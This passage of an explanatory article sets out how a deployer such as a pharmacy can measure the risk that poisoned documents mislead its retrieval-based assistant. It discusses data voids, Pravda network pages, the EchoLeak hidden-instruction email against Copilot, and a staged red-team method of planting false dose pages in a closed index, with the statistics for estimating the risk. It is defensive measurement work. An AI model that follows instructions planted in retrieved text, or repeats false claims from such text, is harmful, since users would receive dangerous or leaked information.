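Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. They present this as an alternative to "grooming", in which someone floods the web with falsehoods so that models will absorb or retrieve them. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for broad questions as well as narrow ones.

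The two explanations conflict less for a system that retrieves documents. A void is a question with a low competition level, in Chang and colleagues' sense, and an attacker can fill one without influencing training. The model receives the same page whether the Pravda sites were aimed at chatbots or only at human readers. The authors acknowledge that somebody can create a void deliberately. Lawfare describes how a story with distinctive terms can spread through fringe outlets until a search for those terms finds little else.

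A question about a rarely used medicine is the pharmacy's equivalent of a void, so an audit that asked only about paracetamol would probably underestimate the risk.

Planted material can also arrive through a trusted source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that some Wikipedia articles link to the network. A company that blocked every Pravda site but copied Wikipedia could still import some of the network's claims. Counting poisoned documents by their web address would miss those claims.

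### Demonstrations, attempts and harm

Some of the best-known cases are demonstrations by researchers rather than attacks on real users. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. The researchers who disclosed it in 2025 showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. This proves that a route existed from an outsider's message, through retrieval from a private collection, to a harmful result. Microsoft has since closed that route. The demonstration doesn't provide a rate, because a single case has no denominator.

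None of these studies counted the users misled by a poisoned document. The instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found and the scam advertisement in Unit 42's report are evidence of attempted attacks, not of their effects. Google judged that many of the cases it found were experiments or pranks by website authors. The Pravda audits come closer to observed effects, since real products gave false answers with planted pages among their sources, but auditors rather than ordinary users asked the questions.

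Successful attacks may be the least likely to be discovered. If the pharmacy's assistant tells a customer that 8 grams is safe, and the customer complains, the engineers will probably suspect that the model made the figure up. They will find the edited page only if the system recorded which passages it used. A crude command that makes the assistant write nonsense is much easier to notice, so published cases are likely to include too many crude commands and too few false claims. Security companies also have more reason to publish the attacks they find than to report a month in which they found none.

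Web scans miss cases for other reasons too. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because their phrase list doesn't cover disguised wording, most other languages or text inside images. A site can show an instruction only to AI agents and an ordinary page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawling. The archive may under-represent hostile instructions for AI systems, because the owners who forbid crawling may be the same people who would write them.

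None of these measurements covers a company's own documents, and the web rates are a poor substitute. They could be too high for a folder of approved leaflets that only three employees can edit, and far too low for a mailbox that accepts text from anyone who knows the address or a wiki that disgruntled staff can change. A company that found a poisoned document in its files would have little reason to announce it, and outsiders can't search for one. People's questions are also private. Chatbot companies and the pharmacy each hold records of the questions put to their own products, so outside researchers can't measure the share of traffic, although the pharmacy can.

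## How a deployer can estimate the risk of its own system

The pharmacy's engineers can measure most of the inputs to their forecast by attacking a copy of their own system. They can't measure prevalence this way, so they have to use a range.

### Preparing the test

The engineers begin by listing everyone who can get text into the corpus. In the risk catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues, a document source is internal, authenticated (open to people with an account) or open. An internal source makes corpus poisoning and three other risks less likely but doesn't remove them. The catalogue doesn't lower the likelihood for an authenticated source, which seems right for a wiki where anyone can register but too strict for a supplier portal with a dozen known users. Different groups write the pharmacy's leaflets, advice pages and wiki, so each source needs its own entry. The entry should also record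 how often the system copies the source.

Next they draw a random sample of real customer questions, remove personal details, sort the questions into groups and mark the likely targets. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate is meaningful only as an estimate of a defined quantity, which requires stating what counts as success, what the attacker can do and which population of attack goals the test questions represent. Their examples come from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One evaluation used 160 requests that supposedly violated AI companies' policies, but of the ten in the political category, they judged only one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. If nobody checks the pharmacy's list of "dose questions", it could also include questions that don't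 belong there, which would make the results misleading.

The engineers should mark the likely targets before running any attack, or they may label a question a likely target because the attack worked on it. They should also sample extra questions from rare groups. If 2% of customers ask about adult doses of paracetamol, a random sample of 1,000 questions will contain only about 20 on that topic. The engineers can instead take 200 of them from the log, as long as they weight each group by its real share of traffic when they combine the results.

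They then plant false pages in a copy of the index that no customer can reach. They add a marker to each page's record so that they can find its chunks in the logs. A harmless false claim, such as the wrong colour for a packet of tablets, limits the damage if a page gets into the live system. But the model may be more likely to repeat a wrong colour than a wrong dose, because its training covered the usual paracetamol limit and probably not the packaging. A few tests with false doses in the closed copy would show how large the difference is.

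The number of planted pages should match what an attacker could plausibly manage. In *Reliability Stress Testing*, planting five documents per query instead of one left the hybrid retriever's exposure on SciFact at 100% but lowered the share of queries that still had relevant evidence in the top ten from 64.7% to 54.7%. The paper describes its conditions as stress assumptions, not estimates of how often attacks happen. The pharmacy's engineers might write 20 versions of the false dose page and test them one at a time, since pages planted together would compete with each other.

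### Logging and scoring

For every question, the log should record the three indicators that Yin and colleagues used, one each for retrieval, reranking and the answer. It should also record the number of poisoned passages, the genuine passages beside them and the full answer. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a flawed success rate afterwards unless they logged this kind of detail.

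The engineers run the same questions on a clean copy and score both sets of answers by the same rule. This matters most when the outcome is rare, because a judge's errors can then outnumber the real successes. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose α is 0.48%, TPR is 95% and FPR is 1%. The measured rate is 1.45%, three times the truth. On the clean copy the same judge would report about 1%, and subtracting that leaves 0.45%.

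Subtracting one run's rate from the other's works only if the judge makes the same errors in both runs. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other, so it rates them at 60% and 46%. An engineer comparing two models therefore has to check the judge against human labels for each model separately.

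The whole test then needs repeating with pages adapted to the pharmacy's own retriever, reranker and chunk length, and with different assumptions about how much of the customer's wording the attacker knows. The engineers should record how many attempts each result took. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With p = 1% and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one jailbreaking study allowed its own method 392 answers per request and a rival method only one, and reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the rival. The pharmacy needs the rate for a single answer, since each customer normally asks once. If the engineers pick out the page with the highest success rate among their 20, they should measure its rate again on new questions,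 because the highest of several measured rates is usually partly due to luck.

### Direct and staged estimates

Suppose the engineers want to know the risk across all customer questions while one of the false dose pages is in the corpus. They can measure it directly by running the whole system on 1,000 random questions, 50 for each version of the page, and counting the successful attacks. They find 5, so the estimated risk is 0.5%.

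The textbook 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.06% to 0.94%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated data. With 100 questions, it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with no successes at all its width shrinks to zero. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes. For a measured proportion p̂ in n runs, with z = 1.96, it is

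$$\frac{n\hat p + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}}{n+z^2}.$$

For 5 successes in 1,000 runs, this gives a range of 0.21% to 1.17%. The upper end is more than five times the lower end, and the engineers have paid for 995 model runs in which the attack failed.

Rare failures are hard to measure in other fields too. *A risk analysis framework for real-time control systems* (2021) notes that directly simulating an event with probability p takes on the order of 1/p independent samples. One remedy is subset simulation, which *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) describes as rewriting a small probability as a product of larger conditional ones, each easier to estimate. The events have to be nested, so that each can happen only if the one before it has. *Adaptive multilevel subset simulation with selective refinement* (2022) applies this method to complex physical systems. Poisoning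 through retrieval already has this nested structure, since the poisoned passage has to reach the context before it can mislead the model, and the early stages take fewer resources to test.

In a staged test, the engineers put 100,000 questions, about ten weeks' worth, through the retriever and reranker without generating answers. A poisoned passage reaches the context for 600 of them, so exposure is 0.6%. The engineers then give the model a random sample of 200 of those contexts, and it produces the attacker's answer for 160, or 80%. The estimated risk is 0.006 × 0.80, or 0.48%.

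The interval comes from the relative variance of each factor, meaning its variance divided by its square. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so for two independent estimates the relative variance of the product is approximately the sum of the two relative variances. A proportion p measured in n trials has variance p(1 − p)/n and therefore relative variance (1 − p)/(np), where np is the number of successes. Writing e for exposure and s for success given exposure,

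$$\frac{1-e}{n_e\,e} + \frac{1-s}{n_s\,s} = \frac{0.994}{600} + \frac{0.20}{160} = 0.00166 + 0.00125 = 0.00291.$$

The square root is 0.054, which means that the standard error is 5.4% of the estimate. The 95% interval is

$$0.48\% \times \exp(\pm 1.96 \times 0.054),$$

or 0.43% to 0.53%.

For the direct test, the relative variance is 0.995/5, or 0.199, so the standard error is 45% of the estimate. Full runs would need about 71,000 model calls to match the precision of the staged test. The staged test used 200 calls, a fifth as many as the direct test.

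Comparing the two terms in the sum also shows where further effort would help. Here they are about equal, so ten times as many model calls would reduce the standard error only from 5.4% to 4.2%.

A staged test is also less sensitive to the judge's errors. Most of the answers it scores are real successes, so the judge in the earlier example would change 0.48% to 0.46%, even without subtracting the result of a clean run.

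The saving in computation is smaller if the reranker is itself a large language model, as in the shopping assistant. But the engineers need to run the reranker only on questions for which the retriever returned a marked chunk, since no other question can be exposed. They could reduce the computation further by testing only the questions they marked as likely targets, but they would miss any others that retrieve the false page.

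### When no attack succeeds

If the engineers see no successes in n independent runs, the risk isn't necessarily zero. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 full runs without a successful attack, the risk could still be 0.3%. At the pharmacy's 500,000 questions a year, that would be about 125 poisoned answers in a month of continuous poisoning.

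The staged test again gives a tighter limit. If none of the 200 exposed contexts led to the attacker's answer, the conditional risk could still be as high as 1.5%, but multiplying that by an exposure of 0.6% gives a deployment-level risk of at most about 0.01%.

The rule applies to independent runs. If the engineers ask 30 questions ten times each and the system answers each question the same way every time, they have 30 independent observations, not 300, and the upper limit is near 10% rather than 1%. The limit also applies only to the attack they tested.

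### What can invalidate the staged estimate

The contexts given to the model must be drawn at random from the exposed contexts. Suppose an engineer instead picks 200 in which the false page looks especially convincing, and the attack succeeds in 190. The estimate rises to 0.57%, above the upper end of the proper interval. A random draw also weights each query correctly, which avoids the error from multiplying separate averages.

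A subtler problem is that the variance formula treats the 200 contexts as independent, although they contain only 20 versions of the false page and a persuasive version will tend to succeed repeatedly. Dahal and Xiong's queries shared planted passages in groups of ten, so they calculated intervals for the effects of defences by resampling whole groups. The pharmacy's engineers could do the same with versions of the page. A program would draw 20 versions at random from the 20, allowing repeats, recalculate the estimate from all the data for those versions, and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval for exposure should be calculated the same way, because one version may account for a large part of the 600 exposures. If customers often ask the same thing in nearly the same words, those questions should also be resampled as a group.

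Ignoring the groups can make a result look far more certain than it is. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play games, resampling whole groups of related trials produced intervals that were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals. If the pharmacy's interval widened by the same factor on the logarithmic scale, it would run from 0.31% to 0.74%.

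Resampling can't make up for having very few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary resampling of single questions gave overly narrow intervals in small samples, as did a version of the textbook formula that allows for groups. A deployer who tests five false pages on thousands of questions still learns little about how a sixth would do.

The staged estimate also leaves out unexposed questions that get the attacker's answer. If the system gives that answer to 0.1% of the 99,400 unexposed questions, the total rate is 0.58% rather than 0.48%. Checking this by running the model takes many runs. If 200 unexposed runs produced no such answers, the upper limit on their rate would still be 1.5%, about three times the risk the engineers are trying to measure.

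The engineers can reduce the number of model runs by comparing contexts first. If a question gets exactly the same context from the poisoned copy and the clean copy, the poison can't have affected the answer, provided the assistant keeps no memory between sessions. The engineers then need to run the model only on unexposed questions whose context changed, for example because the false page displaced a leaflet.

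### From the test to a monthly forecast

The pharmacy answers about 41,700 questions a month. At 0.48%, a page that stayed poisoned all month would produce 200 poisoned answers. The engineers multiply this by prevalence, here the share of time that the corpus contains such a page:

| Prevalence | Poisoned days a year | Expected answers a month, staged | Expected answers a month, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
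| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.2 (0.18–0.22) | 0.2 (0.09–0.49) |
| 1% | 3.7 | 2.0 (1.8–2.2) | 2.1 (0.9–4.9) |
| 10% | 37 | 20 (18–22) | 21 (9–49) |
| 100% | 365 | 200 (180–222) | 208 (89–485) |

The intervals in brackets cover only sampling error and assume that the runs are independent. Even the direct test's interval is narrow compared with the thousandfold range of prevalence. To improve a forecast, the engineers would probably gain more from studying the wiki's edit history, which shows how often people make false edits and how long those edits last, than from running more questions. For example, one harmful edit a year that stays in the index for a week gives a prevalence of 1.9%.

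These are averages. At a prevalence of 1%, a single incident lasting 3.7 days would produce about 24 poisoned answers in one month and none in the other eleven.

False pages about drug interactions and false pages about opening hours each need their own test and their own version of the table. Severity belongs in a separate column. If the engineers multiplied each count by a harm score instead, a total of 50 could mean one overdose or 50 customers who arrived after closing time. A separate column also lets a pharmacist who disagrees with the harm scores change them without altering the measurements.

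### Whether a strategic attacker has a probability

The forecast treats attacks as events with a frequency, like storms. Terrorism researchers have long disputed whether this is legitimate. Barry Ezell and colleagues, defending the practice of the US Department of Homeland Security, argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that assigning a probability to an attack is not fundamentally different from assigning one to a natural hazard.

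Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that an attacker may respond to the estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the ranking is wrong because the attacker acted on it. A different attacker might choose whichever attack the experts ranked first, in which case a random ranking would have predicted the attack just as well.

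Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's invented example, plan A has a 30% chance of success, plan B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. A defender who relies on these figures expects plan B and defends only against that. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker switches to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the same budget between defenses against A and B saves 576,000. Anyone can do similar research on the pharmacy's assistant by asking it questions and noting which topics its sources barely cover.

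Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows, then choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* found that event trees, which assign a probability to each step of an attack, are not enough on their own to model terrorism.

It is also reasonable to use frequencies, because many people who plant text are vandals or marketers who will never look at the pharmacy's defences, and the wiki's history is a fair guide to how often they act. Worst-case reasoning can also rule out almost any deployment. If prevalence might be 100%, the worst case is 200 poisoned answers every month, and no assistant that copies a public wiki would go live. Managers also need some idea of how common poisoning and the assistant's ordinary mistakes are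 to divide a budget between them. Brown and Cox would answer, as they did to Ezell in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that attackers often know things the defender doesn't, and that no expert who lacks that knowledge can give a valid probability.

The engineers of a system like the pharmacy's can use both approaches: a range of frequencies for vandals and marketers, and a scenario for a determined attacker. The scenario doesn't need an estimate of prevalence. At 0.48%, a false dose page produces between six and seven poisoned answers a day, so if staff find such pages within a week, one incident causes about 46 poisoned answers. A careful attacker would plant the most effective version, so the scenario should use the highest rate from the adapted attacks, although that rate is an upper bound only for the attacks tested.

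Managers can also start from the risk they are willing to accept. If they accept at most one poisoned dose answer a month, the break-even prevalence is 1/200, or just under two days a year. They then only have to judge whether false pages would stay in the index for longer than that, rather than guess an exact probability. More frequent checks make a longer stay less likely.

### Which measure informs which decision

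| Decision | Measure to use | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model or prompt | Conditional risk at several doses | Candidates on the same contexts, drawn at random from the exposed ones, with the judge checked for each candidate |
| Who may write to the index | End-to-end risk and a range of prevalence, for each source | The same false page planted in each source, and the time before someone removes it |
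| Reranker | Exposure in the context, and end-to-end risk | Reranker on and off, with attacks adapted to each set-up |
| Monitoring | Poisoned answers per day while the page is present | Answers prevented by finding the page sooner, against the cost of false alarms |
| Launch | Deployment-level risk by query group, with severity in a separate column | The likely range of prevalence against the break-even value, and the loss from one targeted incident |
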